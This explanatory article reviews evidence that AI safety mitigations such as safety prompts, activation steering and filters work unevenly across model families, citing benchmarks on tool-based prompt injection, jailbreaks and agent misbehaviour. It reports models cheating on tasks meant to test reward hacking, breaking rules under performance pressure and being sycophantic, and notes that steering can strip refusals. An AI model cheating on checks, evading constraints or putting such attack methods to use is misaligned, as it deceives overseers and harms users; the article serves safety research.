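# Why AI safety mitigations fail to transfer between model families, and what that means for mandated controls

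## Safety mitigations, model families and what transfer means

A safety mitigation is any measure added to an AI model, or to the system around it, to reduce a harmful behaviour. It may be a paragraph of instructions, a round of extra training, an adjustment to the model's internal calculations while it runs, or a separate program that blocks dangerous requests. Researchers usually develop a mitigation on one or a few models and then apply it to others, where its effect can be quite different. In *MCP-SafetyBench*, Zong, Shen and colleagues (2025) added the same safety prompt before users' requests to 13 language models that were using outside tools while under attack. The attack success rate (the share of test attacks that produce the harmful behaviour, so lower is safer) fell on seven models, by up to about 9 percentage points, and rose on six, by up to about 5, though one of those rises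 was a negligible 0.01 points.

A mitigation transfers if it remains effective on a model it was not developed on. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, observe that most defences against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) are validated on a single model. This matters for regulation because regulators who require a named technique, rather than a test result, assume that the technique works on every model the rule covers.

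### From training to deployment

A language model is a network of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Training sets the strengths of the connections between the units, which are called weights. The numbers that pass through the layers as the model processes and generates text are called activations, and they change with every text.

Developers build a model in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. They first collect and clean an enormous body of data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples to predict what comes next in that data. The result is a base model, which completes text but does not follow instructions (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). Mitigations at this stage act on the data. A developer can leave out material on a dangerous subject so that the model never learns it, which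 seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can talk to. Developers first show it examples of instructions with good answers. Then people rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Most of a model's refusal habits come from this stage, and so do several mitigations. Adversarial training uses attacks written by developers to train the model to handle them, and unlearning trains it to lose a particular dangerous ability. All of these methods are fine-tuning in the broad sense, because they further train an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data, which changes its weights.

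The remaining mitigations do not change the model's weights. The deployer can put safety instructions in the system prompt, a text placed before the user's first message. These instructions work only because the model learned to follow instructions in post-training. Someone with access to the model's internals can add a steering vector, a direction in the activations, to shift its behaviour while it runs. Other mitigations operate outside the model. Filters screen its inputs and outputs, sandboxes restrict what it can access, and people approve its actions. The same filter can be used with different models, although the answers it screens will differ.

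Helm and colleagues tested a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, under 100 different system prompts, changing only the system prompt. The attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%. A safety result for Gemma therefore depends on the system prompt used in the test, and two laboratories that test the same model can get very different results without either making a mistake.

### Families, versions and sizes

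A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a line of architecture, training data and training methods, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma. Families are a natural basis for predicting where a mitigation will work, and some evidence supports this. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 models with downloadable weights and measured how often they refused harmless requests and complied with harmful ones. Both error rates varied less within families than between them. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, which have about 7 and 8 billion weights, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 6.6% to 8.6% and harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%. Successive generations of Qwen models refused few harmless prompts. However, the audit covered so few generations per family that the differences between families were not statistically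 significant.

Newer versions can also behave very differently from older ones. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested models in 40 scenarios where they were under pressure to hit a performance target and breaking a rule was the tempting way to do it. Across nine pairs of older and newer models from the same product line, the rate of misbehaviour fell in five and rose in four. Most of these changes were within the noise, but two increases were not. The rate rose from 40% to 63% between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, and from 6% to 21% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5.

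Model size doesn't consistently predict misbehavior either. In the same benchmark, the larger of two Qwen3.6 models misbehaved less than the smaller (29% against 44%), while the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models misbehaved somewhat more (36% against 29%, a small difference given only 80 runs per model). *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that in Google's Gemini 2.5, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic (readier to tell users what they want to hear) than the smaller Flash model, but in Gemini 3.0 Pro was slightly less sycophantic than Flash.

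Some apparent differences between model families may be due to model size and age. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) fitted a statistical model in which family explained almost nothing after accounting for size and release date. It covered only four families, so the result is more a caution than a finding.

These four studies are also limited because they compare how models behave as released, not how a mitigation changes that behaviour. Two models in the same family could give harmful answers at the same rate and still respond to the same safety prompt in opposite ways. Helm and colleagues measured the effect of a mitigation directly. They tuned a defence on one model and applied it to another, and for 30 target models they could also test a defence tuned on a model from the same provider. Judged by a keyword search for refusal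 phrases, the same-provider defence did no better than one tuned on a randomly chosen model. "Same provider" is looser than "same family" (Google makes both Gemini and Gemma), and they tested only one type of defence, which places an example of an attack and a refusal before the user's prompt. Still, this is the most direct evidence among the five studies, and it gives little support to the idea that knowing a model's developer helps predict which mitigations will transfer.

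### Three senses of "transfer"

The word covers three different claims, and a mitigation can pass on one and fail on another.

The most literal kind of transfer is copying the prompt, vector or weights themselves. Prompts are easy to copy because any language model accepts any text. Steering vectors are harder. Each is a list of numbers, one for each dimension of the activations at some layer, and there is no reason for dimension 500 to mean the same thing in two different models. This problem arose even within one model family in *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), which steered models away from making harmful calls to software tools. To move a vector from Llama-3.1-8B to the 70B version, the researchers ran both models on the same harmless inputs, fitted a linear map from one set of activations to the other, and applied the map to the vector. Direct copying does sometimes work.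 *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) exchanged safety vectors between 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of a model, and safety improved in both, though by differing amounts. Weights are the hardest to copy, because the weight changes from fine-tuning fit only a model of the same shape. Transferring safety training between families therefore usually means repeating the training procedure on the new model.

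In the second sense, transfer means repeating the recipe on the new model and accepting whatever result it produces. Bonás and colleagues used one recipe to choose the layer and strength of steering for each model, and it produced very different settings. It chose layer 18 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B and layer 26 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The strength it chose for suppressing harmful calls was 4 in the same Llama model, 0.25 in Ministral-3-8B and zero in the Qwen model. Helm and colleagues' experiment involved both kinds of transfer. They tried 220 candidate examples on each development model and kept the best, which is a recipe, and then used the winner unchanged on other models, which is copying. Repeating a recipe takes more work than copying because somebody needs access to the new model and has to run tests on it.

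In the third sense, transfer means only that the new model reaches the same result by any method, such as fewer than 10% harmful answers on a given test. One model may do this with a prompt and another with a filter. This is the sense that matters to the people the system might harm, but reaching the same result doesn't show whether any particular mitigation produced it.

### How transfer fails

Sometimes a mitigation that works on one model does nothing on another. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) tested defences against malicious instructions hidden in documents and worded to blend in with them. One defence, spotlighting, marks untrusted text so that the model can distinguish that text from its instructions. Spotlighting cut attack success from 14.4% to 6.7% on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, but made no detectable difference on Llama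 3.1 8B, where the rate went from 22.2% to 23.3%.

A milder failure is when a mitigation transfers but has a weaker effect. When Bonás and colleagues mapped their vectors into larger models from the same families, harmful tool calls fell by 35 points in Llama-3.1-70B but by less than 8 in Ministral-3-14B. Someone who had seen only the Llama result would have greatly overestimated the effect in Ministral.

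A mitigation that works on one model can make another less safe, which is worse than having no effect, and this is not rare. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran 100 attack prompts on six models, with and without defences that alter or screen the prompt before the model answers it. Four of the six refused every attack without any defence. Yet every defence raised attack success on at least one model, including some of those four, where it rose from zero to at most 11%. The effect can also depend on language. In simulations of several AI agents interacting, *Alignment Backfire* (2026) found that a safety intervention helped in English across the models it compared, but backfired in Japanese in Llama only. The comparison with other models rests on about ten runs for each combination of model, language and condition, so the finding that the intervention did not backfire in them in Japanese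 is tentative.

A mitigation can also keep its main effect but have a new side effect. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) switched off a few internal features tied to harmful output in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, and all three gave harmful answers less often. But the Llama and Qwen models also began to drift out of the language they were supposed to answer in, and became less fluent (76% and 79% on the paper's measure, against 95% for Gemma). A test that counts only harmful answers would not detect these side effects.

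Some side effects come from the defence itself rather than from a failure of transfer. Helm and colleagues' refusal examples cut the share of harmless requests that models answered from 73% to 41%, even on the models for which they had chosen the examples. The drop was no larger when they chose the defence by a model's provider than when they chose it at random.

### Effect and residual rate

Much confusion about transfer comes from mixing up two numbers. The effect of a mitigation is the harmful-behaviour rate without it minus the rate with it, on the same model and the same test, in percentage points. The residual rate is what remains with the mitigation in place. For attacks, Helm and colleagues write the effect of a defence $c$ on a model $f$ as

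$$\Delta = \mathrm{ASR}(f, \varnothing) - \mathrm{ASR}(f, c),$$

where ASR is the attack success rate and $\varnothing$ means no defence. The second term on the right is the residual rate. A negative $\Delta$ means that the defence made matters worse.

An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that a developer applies one mitigation to three models:

| Invented model | Rate without mitigation | Residual rate | Effect (points) |
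|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 30 |
| B | 12% | 10% | 2 |
| C | 30% | 35% | −5 |

If the law allows at most 10% harmful answers, A and B both pass and C fails. But the mitigation removed three quarters of A's harmful answers and only a sixth of B's. B passes because its rate was already close to the limit. An inspector who saw only the rates after mitigation would conclude that the mitigation works on both models, and might then recommend it for a fourth. The difference also matters if the mitigation breaks or an attacker gets round it, because A would go back to 40% and B only to 12%.

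In real results, too, models can rank differently by effect than by residual rate. The study of camouflaged attacks also tried paraphrasing, which rewords the untrusted text before the model reads it. Attack success fell from 14.4% to 4.4% on Claude Haiku and from 22.2% to 10.0% on Llama. The effect was slightly larger on Llama (12 points against 10), but more than twice as many attacks still succeeded there. With 90 attacks per model, neither difference is firm.

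In *Breaking the Assumptions*, the residual rates reflect the models more than the defences. Phi-4 and Granite accounted for most of the remaining risk whichever defence was in place. Without defences, the other four models refused everything and the average rate across all six was 13.3%, so Phi-4 and Granite must have averaged about 40%. A table showing only residual rates would therefore have made any of the defences look good on the other four models.

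A low starting rate also limits what a test can show. Bonás and colleagues' procedure set the strength to zero for Qwen3.5-9B because the model had made no candidate harmful calls in 340 development responses, so there was nothing to suppress. It remains unknown whether suppression would have worked on that model if it had been needed.

Measuring a mitigation's effect requires running the model without it. This is easy for a prompt or a filter. For safety training, it requires the model from just before that training, which the developer may keep private. The base model is a poor substitute because it does not follow instructions. An outside tester can often measure a commercial model's residual rate without being able to tell which of its safeguards produced it.

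## Safety instructions in prompts

Safety instructions are the easiest mitigation to compare across models because a tester can run every model with and without the same instruction. In one comparison from 2026, a short reminder cut the rate of a dangerous behaviour by 92 percentage points on one model and had no effect on another.

### How an instruction takes effect

A chat model receives its input as one long text. Software joins the system prompt, the user's message and any output from outside tools, marks where each part begins, and splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model calculates activations for each token partly from the tokens before it, and predicts the reply one token at a time. A safety instruction near the start therefore affects the activations of every later token and the probability of each possible reply, but no separate part of the network checks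 the reply against the instruction.

A safety instruction works only because developers rewarded the model in post-training for following instructions. A base model might continue a list of rules with more rules. Pan, Wu and Yao (2026) add in *SafeRedirect* that models with this training usually give the system prompt more weight than the user's text. They expect the same safety instruction to have less effect in a user's message, though they did not test this.

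Developers carry out this training in different ways, so an instruction that overrides the user's request in one model may not override it in another. In a small experiment, Zong and colleagues added alarming warnings to the descriptions of harmless code-management tools and had four models use them. None of the models refused, but GPT-5 and Grok-4 made the new code repositories private as a precaution, while GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B kept the default settings.

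### One prompt on 13 models

The same researchers' main experiment, MCP-SafetyBench, has 245 tasks on real servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The tasks cover financial analysis, navigation, code repositories, web browsing and web search. Each includes one of 20 types of attack. The attack may be in a tool's description, in the software that passes messages between the model and its tools, or in the user's request. Programs check whether the attack succeeded.

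Zong and colleagues placed a safety prompt of about a page before each request. It told the model to refuse malicious requests, stop if an operation could delete files or expose passwords, watch for strange tool calls, and err on the side of caution. Across the 13 models, the weighted attack success rate fell from 39.88% to 38.65%. The p-value was 0.29, which means a prompt with no effect would produce a difference at least this large 29% of the time.

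That average combines models that improved with models that got worse. With the prompt, attack success fell by 8.98 percentage points on OpenAI's o4-mini, from 48% to about 39%, and rose by 5.30 points on Moonshot's Kimi-K2, from 38% to about 43%. o4-mini was the most vulnerable of the 13 models without the prompt, but it was less vulnerable than Kimi-K2 once the prompt was added.

Seven of the nine proprietary models improved (all but the two Claude models), while all four models with downloadable weights (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-235B and GLM-4.5) got worse. With 245 tasks, a shift of 5 points on a single model could be chance, but it is harder to dismiss the result when all four got worse. It is less clear which shared trait explains this. Being downloadable can't itself change how a model processes a prompt, but all four also come from Chinese developers, whose post-training may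 differ from that of the American companies in the test.

The results also differ by type of attack. The prompt worked well against dangers it describes. Attack success fell by 21.5 points for malicious code execution, by 21.4 for theft of passwords and other credentials, and by 10.8 for attempts to gain lasting remote access. Attack success rose by 9.4 points for function overlapping, where a malicious tool has a name close to that of a trusted one, and by 7.3 for preference manipulation, where slanted wording in a tool's description leads the model to choose it. Nine of the 13 models got worse on each of these two attack types.

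In both cases the model picks the wrong tool without doing anything that looks forbidden. The prompt doesn't help with that choice, which would explain why it has no benefit but not why attacks succeed more often. Perhaps a model instructed to put safety first is more likely to choose a tool described as safe, but nobody has tested this. The largest rise, 23.1 points for the misuse of excessive privileges, means little because the published rates imply that this category has only one task, on which three models went from resisting the attack to falling for it.

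The mix of attacks largely explains the flat average. Judging by the same rates, the three types where the prompt clearly helped make up 29 of the 245 tasks, and the two where it clearly did harm make up 45. The losses on those 45 tasks cancel nearly three quarters of the gains on the 29. The same prompt would have looked successful on a benchmark made up mostly of code execution and credential theft.

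### Reminders for agents that learn

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects, and larger differences between models, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They tested safety prompts on agents that change with experience, in two experiments of very different sizes. Agents are models that carry out tasks over several steps, often with tools.

In the smaller experiment, an agent kept a memory of past interactions that had earned good feedback and consulted it for each new case. Such an agent can learn bad shortcuts; if customers gave high ratings whenever it offered a refund, it may start to offer refunds it has no authority to give. The researchers tested 11 models on 40 cases across sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Every published rate is a multiple of 10%, which implies that each model was tested on ten cases in each field.

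With these memories, GPT-5.2 behaved unsafely in every sales and service case. A safety prompt cut its unsafe rate to zero in sales but left it at 100% in service, so the prompt's effect varied by domain even within one model. With the prompt, Kimi-K2's unsafe rate rose from 80% to 100% in sales and from 50% to 60% in medicine but fell in service and finance, and its average over the 40 cases stayed at 65%. Its rises amount to only two cases in sales and one in medicine, compared with GPT-5.2's drop of ten cases in sales, and could easily be chance.

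The larger experiment is stronger evidence. The researchers reminded agents to treat tools they had made, tools they were reusing and code from outside as potentially unsafe. In 371 cases, the agent searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and came upon a repository containing malicious code. In 25 others, it had made a tool for one task and could reuse it on a sensitive one. These are the rates of unsafe behaviour for the ten models that they tested with the reminder:

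| Model | Malicious code, no reminder | Malicious code, reminder | Tool reuse, no reminder | Tool reuse, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 95% | 3% | 56% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 3% | 40% | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 21% | 24% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 93% | 60% | 44% | 32% |
| Qwen3-max | 94% | 65% | 44% | 36% |
| Grok-4 | 94% | 70% | 48% | 32% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 82% | 66% | 52% | 48% |
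| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 88% | 83% | 32% | 32% |
| Kimi-K2 | 88% | 87% | 40% | 52% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 89% | 89% | 52% | 44% |

Without the reminder, all ten models behaved unsafely in 82% to 95% of the malicious-code cases, so all had plenty of room to improve. The reminder nearly eliminated the behaviour in two models and made no difference to ByteDance's Seed-OSS. With 371 cases per model, chance can't explain a gap of that size. Because Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the outcomes, another Google model's first place should be treated with some caution, but Claude did almost as well.

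A reminder that worked against malicious code did not always work against tool reuse. Although the reminder mentioned both dangers, Claude's rate fell by 83 percentage points on malicious code and not at all on tool reuse. Kimi-K2's rate rose by 12 points on tool reuse, a difference of three cases out of 25.

### A prompt written for one kind of failure

Pan and colleagues began with a weakness that general safety prompts barely reduce. Suppose a programmer asks a model to finish a test for software that detects toxic text. The test file has blanks where the toxic examples should go, and a checking program reports an error until they are filled. The programmer never explicitly asks for harmful text, but the model can clear the error only by writing some. Seven models wrote it in an average of 71.2% of trials across three such tasks, with 100 trials each.

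A general safety prompt told the model to check whether the user's request was harmful and to refuse if it was. This lowered the average only to 55.0%, and the rate on Grok 4.1 Fast rose slightly, from 90.7% to 91.3%. According to Pan and colleagues, a model given such a prompt must still either write the harmful text or abandon the job, and its training favours finishing the job.

SafeRedirect gives the model a different task. If filling in fields for coding or testing requires harmful content, the prompt tells the model to fail the test on purpose, output the word "Refused." and leave every blank unchanged. The average rate of harmful replies fell to 8.0%. GPT-5.2 went from 58.7% to zero, GLM-5 from 50.0% to 0.3%, Kimi K2.5 from 82.3% to 3.0%, Grok from 90.7% to 4.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 82.7% to 4.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 17.0%, and MiniMax M2.7 at between 25% and 29% on all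 three tasks. These rates count only replies that a judge model gave the highest of five harmfulness scores, so some milder harmful text counts as safe.

The Kimi results show why a model family should not be dismissed because some safety prompts fail on it. Kimi-K2 did worse with Zong and colleagues' prompt and hardly responded to the reminder about malicious code. The general prompt in this experiment also had little effect on its successor, Kimi K2.5 (82.3% to 76.0%), but a more specific prompt almost eliminated the problem.

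To find out which parts of SafeRedirect mattered, the researchers removed or weakened one part at a time and repeated the test on three models. The rates of unsafe output were:

| Version of the prompt | Grok 4.1 Fast | MiniMax M2.7 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 90.7% | 69.3% | 82.3% |
| Full prompt | 4.0% | 26.7% | 3.0% |
| Without permission to fail the test | 49.3% | 40.3% | 19.3% |
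| Without the fixed reply "Refused." | 81.7% | 40.3% | 2.7% |
| Without the order to leave the blanks alone | 3.0% | 50.3% | 23.3% |
| With a vague description of the situation | 90.3% | 50.0% | 15.3% |

Permission to fail and a precise description of the situation mattered on all three models. With the vague version, which refers only to tasks that require "generating harmful content", Grok did about as badly as with no prompt. Wording just as vague could satisfy a legal requirement to instruct models not to produce harmful content.

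The other two parts mattered on some models and not on others. The prompt did just as well on Kimi without the fixed reply, so a developer who worked only with Kimi could reasonably have cut it, but the shorter prompt gives 81.7% on Grok. A developer who worked only with Grok could have cut the order to leave the blanks alone, which would have given 23.3% on Kimi. The full prompt transfers better partly because it keeps parts that can look redundant when a developer works with only one model.

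SafeRedirect's success also depends on the kind of task. Pan and colleagues tested both prompts on Grok against attacks that hide a harmful request inside computer code. The general prompt, which had been useless on the task with blanks, cut the success rate of these attacks from 47.6% to 17.0%, while SafeRedirect cut it to 21.0%. The experiments did not include harmless requests, so they do not show how often a prompt that orders the model to fail would spoil legitimate work.

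### Borrowed prompts

A prompt that researchers have validated as a defence can still make another model less safe. In *Lingua-SafetyBench*, Shi, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested models that process both images and text on 100,440 harmful image-request pairs in ten languages, and tried three prompt-based defences from earlier research. The first told the model to think in English and then answer in the user's language. The second had the model examine its own answer and replaced it with a refusal if the model judged it harmful. Both reduced attack success slightly. On Gemini-3, a stronger model, self-examination lowered the attack success rate from 19.7% to 16.7% in English and Chinese and from 25.3% to 19.7% in the other eight languages.

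The third defence adds one sentence after the user's request: "Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question". Shi and colleagues chose this wording because it had generalised best in its developers' tests, but when they tested it, it made attacks succeed more often in nearly every language. On Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models, the relative increase in the attack success rate was 73.5% in English and Chinese and 52.4% in the other languages. Without the prompt, the rates were about 25% and 33%, so these increases would bring them to roughly 43% and 50%.

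Taken literally, the sentence is a request for a full answer and has nothing to do with safety. Shi and colleagues suspect that it strengthens the model's tendency to follow instructions, including harmful ones. Its protective effect in the original tests did not transfer. Developers run this risk whenever they select wording because it scores well, without knowing why it works.

### Fitting the prompt to the model

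A prompt can be useful even if it doesn't transfer, because it takes little effort to write and change, so a developer can write one for each model and test it there. Helm and colleagues got a wide range of results by changing only Gemma's system prompt, which suggests that there is often a lot to gain from doing this.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some ways at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and had room for improvement on child safety. Anthropic largely dealt with these problems by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service. In July it reported that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through its programming interface with no system prompt. The difference appeared in both single exchanges and longer conversations.

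These are favourable conditions, because the company that trained the model also wrote the prompt and could revise it until it worked. The benefit also comes with the chat service rather than the model, so a business that builds its own product on Opus 5 through the API has to supply its own instructions and test whether they work.

General warnings have had mixed results on other recent models. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran 12 agents, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, through 1,072 scenarios twice. In one run, they used the prompt to tell each agent that it was trusted to work independently within its normal role. In the other, they prohibited actions outside that role and told the agent to pay attention to safety risks. Most models behaved more safely with the warning, but the size of the improvement varied. No run omitted both texts, so part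 of the difference may come from the statement of trust making the agents bolder.

Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardianAgentBench*, added safety instructions to the system prompts of agents doing office work such as email and customer service. The agents' scores changed by less than half a point with Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, and rose by 5.5 points with DeepSeek-V3.2. The score measures whether the agent used the right tools and answered correctly, not how often attacks succeeded, so safety could have improved even where the score barely changed. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained the most, but an earlier DeepSeek model was among those that got worse in MCP-SafetyBench. Models from the same developer therefore do not seem to respond to safety instructions in the same way.

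The effect of a safety instruction may change when the model is updated. Anthropic gives its models tasks that they can pass only by cheating, with and without an instruction not to cheat. On coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both cheated 45% of the time without the instruction, but with it the rate was 37.5% for Opus 4.6 and 12.5% for Opus 4.7, according to the technology site All Things How. On tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, the instruction cut cheating by Claude Mythos Preview from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6 cheated more with it (31.6%) than without it (24.0%). The computer-use figures come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. The increase for Opus 4.6 may be noise. But on the coding tasks, the instruction reduced cheating by very different amounts in two successive versions that started at the same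 rate, so a developer who relies on such a prompt has to measure its effect again with each release.

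## Steering a model's internal activations

A safety prompt reaches a model through text, so its effect depends on the wording and on how the developer trained the model to follow instructions. Activation steering instead changes the numbers inside the network while it runs. It requires access to the model's weights, so only developers and people who run downloadable models can use it. Although steering acts on the network directly, its effect still depends heavily on the model. When researchers repeated the same steering methods on dozens of models, many needed their own settings and some did not respond at any layer.

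### From contrasting prompts to a vector

Suppose a developer wants a model to admit uncertainty more often. The developer writes a few hundred questions, each with one answer that admits uncertainty and one that doesn't, and runs the model on both versions. At a chosen layer, the developer records the activations for the answer, a list of a few thousand numbers, and subtracts the second recording from the first. Averaging these differences over all the questions cancels much of what is peculiar to each question. What remains is a vector associated with admitting uncertainty. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, write this mean difference in essentially the following form:

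$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h(x_i, y_i^{+}) - h(x_i, y_i^{-})\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $h(x_i, y_i^{+})$ is the activation when the model reads question $x_i$ with the answer that shows the behaviour, and $h(x_i, y_i^{-})$ is the activation with the answer that doesn't.

To steer the model, the developer adds the vector to the activations at that layer each time the model runs:

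$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda v$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength. A positive value pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative value pushes it away. Alternatively, the developer can project the vector out, which removes whatever part of the activation lies along it:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

where $\hat{v}$ is $v$ scaled to length 1. If an activation had only two numbers, (3, 4), and $\hat{v}$ were (1, 0), adding $2\hat{v}$ would give (5, 4), while projecting $\hat{v}$ out would give (0, 4). Addition moves every activation by the same amount, whether or not it needed moving. Projection removes as much as is there, so it needs no strength setting.

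Both operations can weaken a safety behaviour as easily as strengthen one. Researchers have used them to stop models from refusing harmful requests, so anyone with a model's weights can use steering to weaken its safety training.

### Settings for each model

A developer who moves to a new model normally has to record activations again, because the old vector was computed from the old network's activations. The developer also has to choose the layer and strength again. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) searched every second layer between 25% and 80% of the way through each model. For methods that add a vector, they also tried whole-number strengths from −3 to 3. They discarded any setting that changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts by more than a fixed amount, then kept the remaining setting that worked best on a separate set of examples.

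The chosen settings can differ a lot even between models of similar size. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) steers models toward refusing harmful requests and then suggesting a safe alternative. It uses one vector for each behavior and shifts the balance from the first to the second as the answer grows longer. For Llama-3.1-8B, it steers at layer 13 with starting strengths of 1.5 and 1.0. For Qwen2.5-7B, it uses layer 14 and strengths of 5.0 and 3.0. Part of the gap in strengths may only reflect scale, since activations can be larger in one model than in another. Bonás and colleagues, who steered models away from harmful tool calls, multiply the strength by a scaling factor for this reason.

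With these settings, the share of harmful requests that received a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1% on Llama and fell from 84.3% to 83.1% on Qwen. Qwen already offered alternatives most of the time, so it had little room to improve. Kwon and colleagues' figures imply that unsafe alternatives also rose on Llama, from about 2% of all responses to about 13%.

Developers often apply steering only to some inputs, which adds another setting. Kwon and colleagues' method steers when the activations point, on average, towards refusal. When they measured this signal at a single layer, 74% of the inputs that triggered steering on Llama were harmful, but only 39% were on Qwen, where nearly every input triggered it. Averaging the signal over all layers raised these figures to 96% on Llama and 99% on Qwen.

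AdaSteer, a rival method that adjusts the steering strength to each input, suited Llama much better than Qwen in Kwon and colleagues' tests. It slightly lowered Llama's score on school mathematics problems, from 74.6% to 71.8%, but cut Qwen's from 82.9% to 7.4%. On one benchmark of harmful requests, it raised Llama's refusal rate from 93% to 96% but lowered Qwen's from 95% to 71%. Kwon and colleagues had less reason to tune a competitor's method than their own, and better settings might have avoided some of this damage. But a company that adopted AdaSteer after seeing only the Llama results would have had no warning of the damage to Qwen.

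Some models are hard to fit because they produce too few harmful responses. Bonás and colleagues chose the layer in each model whose activations best predicted harmful tool calls. For Qwen3.5-9B, the examples for this step contained only two harmful responses, both from one group of related scenarios. To get more examples, they ran a compressed copy of each model, which stores its weights less precisely, and used the copy's harmful responses as labels for the original model's activations. A vector built this way from five other languages also worked in Arabic and cut harmful calls by about 22 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B.

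### The same recipes on up to 36 models

The original studies of steering methods usually covered only a few models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) repeated three well-known methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights. They tested factual accuracy and simple word tasks, not refusal or other safety behaviour. Their results are still relevant because safety steering also relies on the assumption that a behaviour has a usable location or direction inside the network.

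DoLa is meant to make models more truthful. It converts the activations at an earlier layer and at the final layer into probabilities for the next token, then favours tokens whose probability rose between the two. The idea is that factual knowledge enters in the later layers. DoLa's developers reported results only for the first generation of Llama.

Da Silva and colleagues tried DoLa on ten models from seven families, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With the best settings they found, the share of questions on which the model chose the true answer rose from 26% to 32% on the original 7-billion-weight Llama and from 23% to 26% on Pythia. It did not change on five models and fell on three, including both Qwen 2 models (39% to 37% on the smaller and 44% to 39% on the larger). On a second measure, the share of probability that the model gives to true answers,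 the larger Qwen 2 model dropped from 63% to 46%. Pythia improved on TruthfulQA, but its accuracy fell from 51% to 48% on a different test, which involved picking the factually correct ending for a news passage.

Even DoLa's original improvement was smaller than reported, because the calculation left out a step that turns the scores into proper probabilities. On the first Llama model, the reported probability on true answers rose from 41% to 64%, but with the step restored it rises only to 52%.

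The other two methods try to replace worked examples in a prompt. If a prompt lists several countries with their capitals, a model will usually continue the pattern for a new country. A function vector adds up the average outputs of a small set of attention heads (the parts of a layer that pass information between tokens) while the model reads such examples. Adding the vector to a prompt with no examples should produce the same behaviour. A task vector is the whole activation at one layer after the model has read the examples, and it replaces the activation for the new prompt. Da Silva and colleagues write both operations as

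$$h \leftarrow \alpha h + \lambda v$$

with $\alpha = 1$ for function vectors and $\alpha = 0$ for task vectors.

They tested these methods on 11 tasks, such as giving antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translations, and compared the result with the same model's accuracy when it saw five examples. The table gives the share of model-task pairs in which steering recovered at least a given part of that accuracy:

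| Part of five-example accuracy recovered | Function vectors, default settings | Function vectors, after a search | Task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| At least 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| At least 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| All of it | 12% | 28% | 16% |

The search raised the share of pairs that reached 90% from 20% to 52%, which means many of the failures with default settings came from the settings and not from the models. But the 52% is optimistic, because Da Silva and colleagues tried up to 64 combinations of strength and number of attention heads at every layer for each model and task, and counted the best score on the same 50 test items. A developer who chose the settings on one set of items and tested them on another would probably do worse.

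The best settings followed no simple rule. When the task was naming capitals, one Mistral model did not respond until the vector included 128 heads, though the default for models of that size was at most 16, and it kept improving up to 512. Function vectors worked better on average in post-trained models than in base models, while task vectors worked worse. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with 13 billion or more weights, which suggests that some failures are confined to small models. Da Silva and colleagues looked for causes in the models' architecture and training but could not settle on one.

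### Prompts that move the wrong way

Steering can improve a model's behaviour on average and still backfire on many prompts. Braun and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B-chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's attitudes and personality. They built steering vectors from seven styles of prompt and measured, for each question, how much steering changed the model's preference for the answer showing the intended behaviour.

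All seven styles moved the average in the right direction, but between 29% and 43% of individual questions moved the wrong way, depending on the style. That share varied even more by behaviour, from 3% for some to 50% for others. A shift in the wrong direction doesn't always change the answer, because the model may already have given one option a much higher probability. Still, a steering vector that improves the average score may make a model less safe on a large minority of requests.

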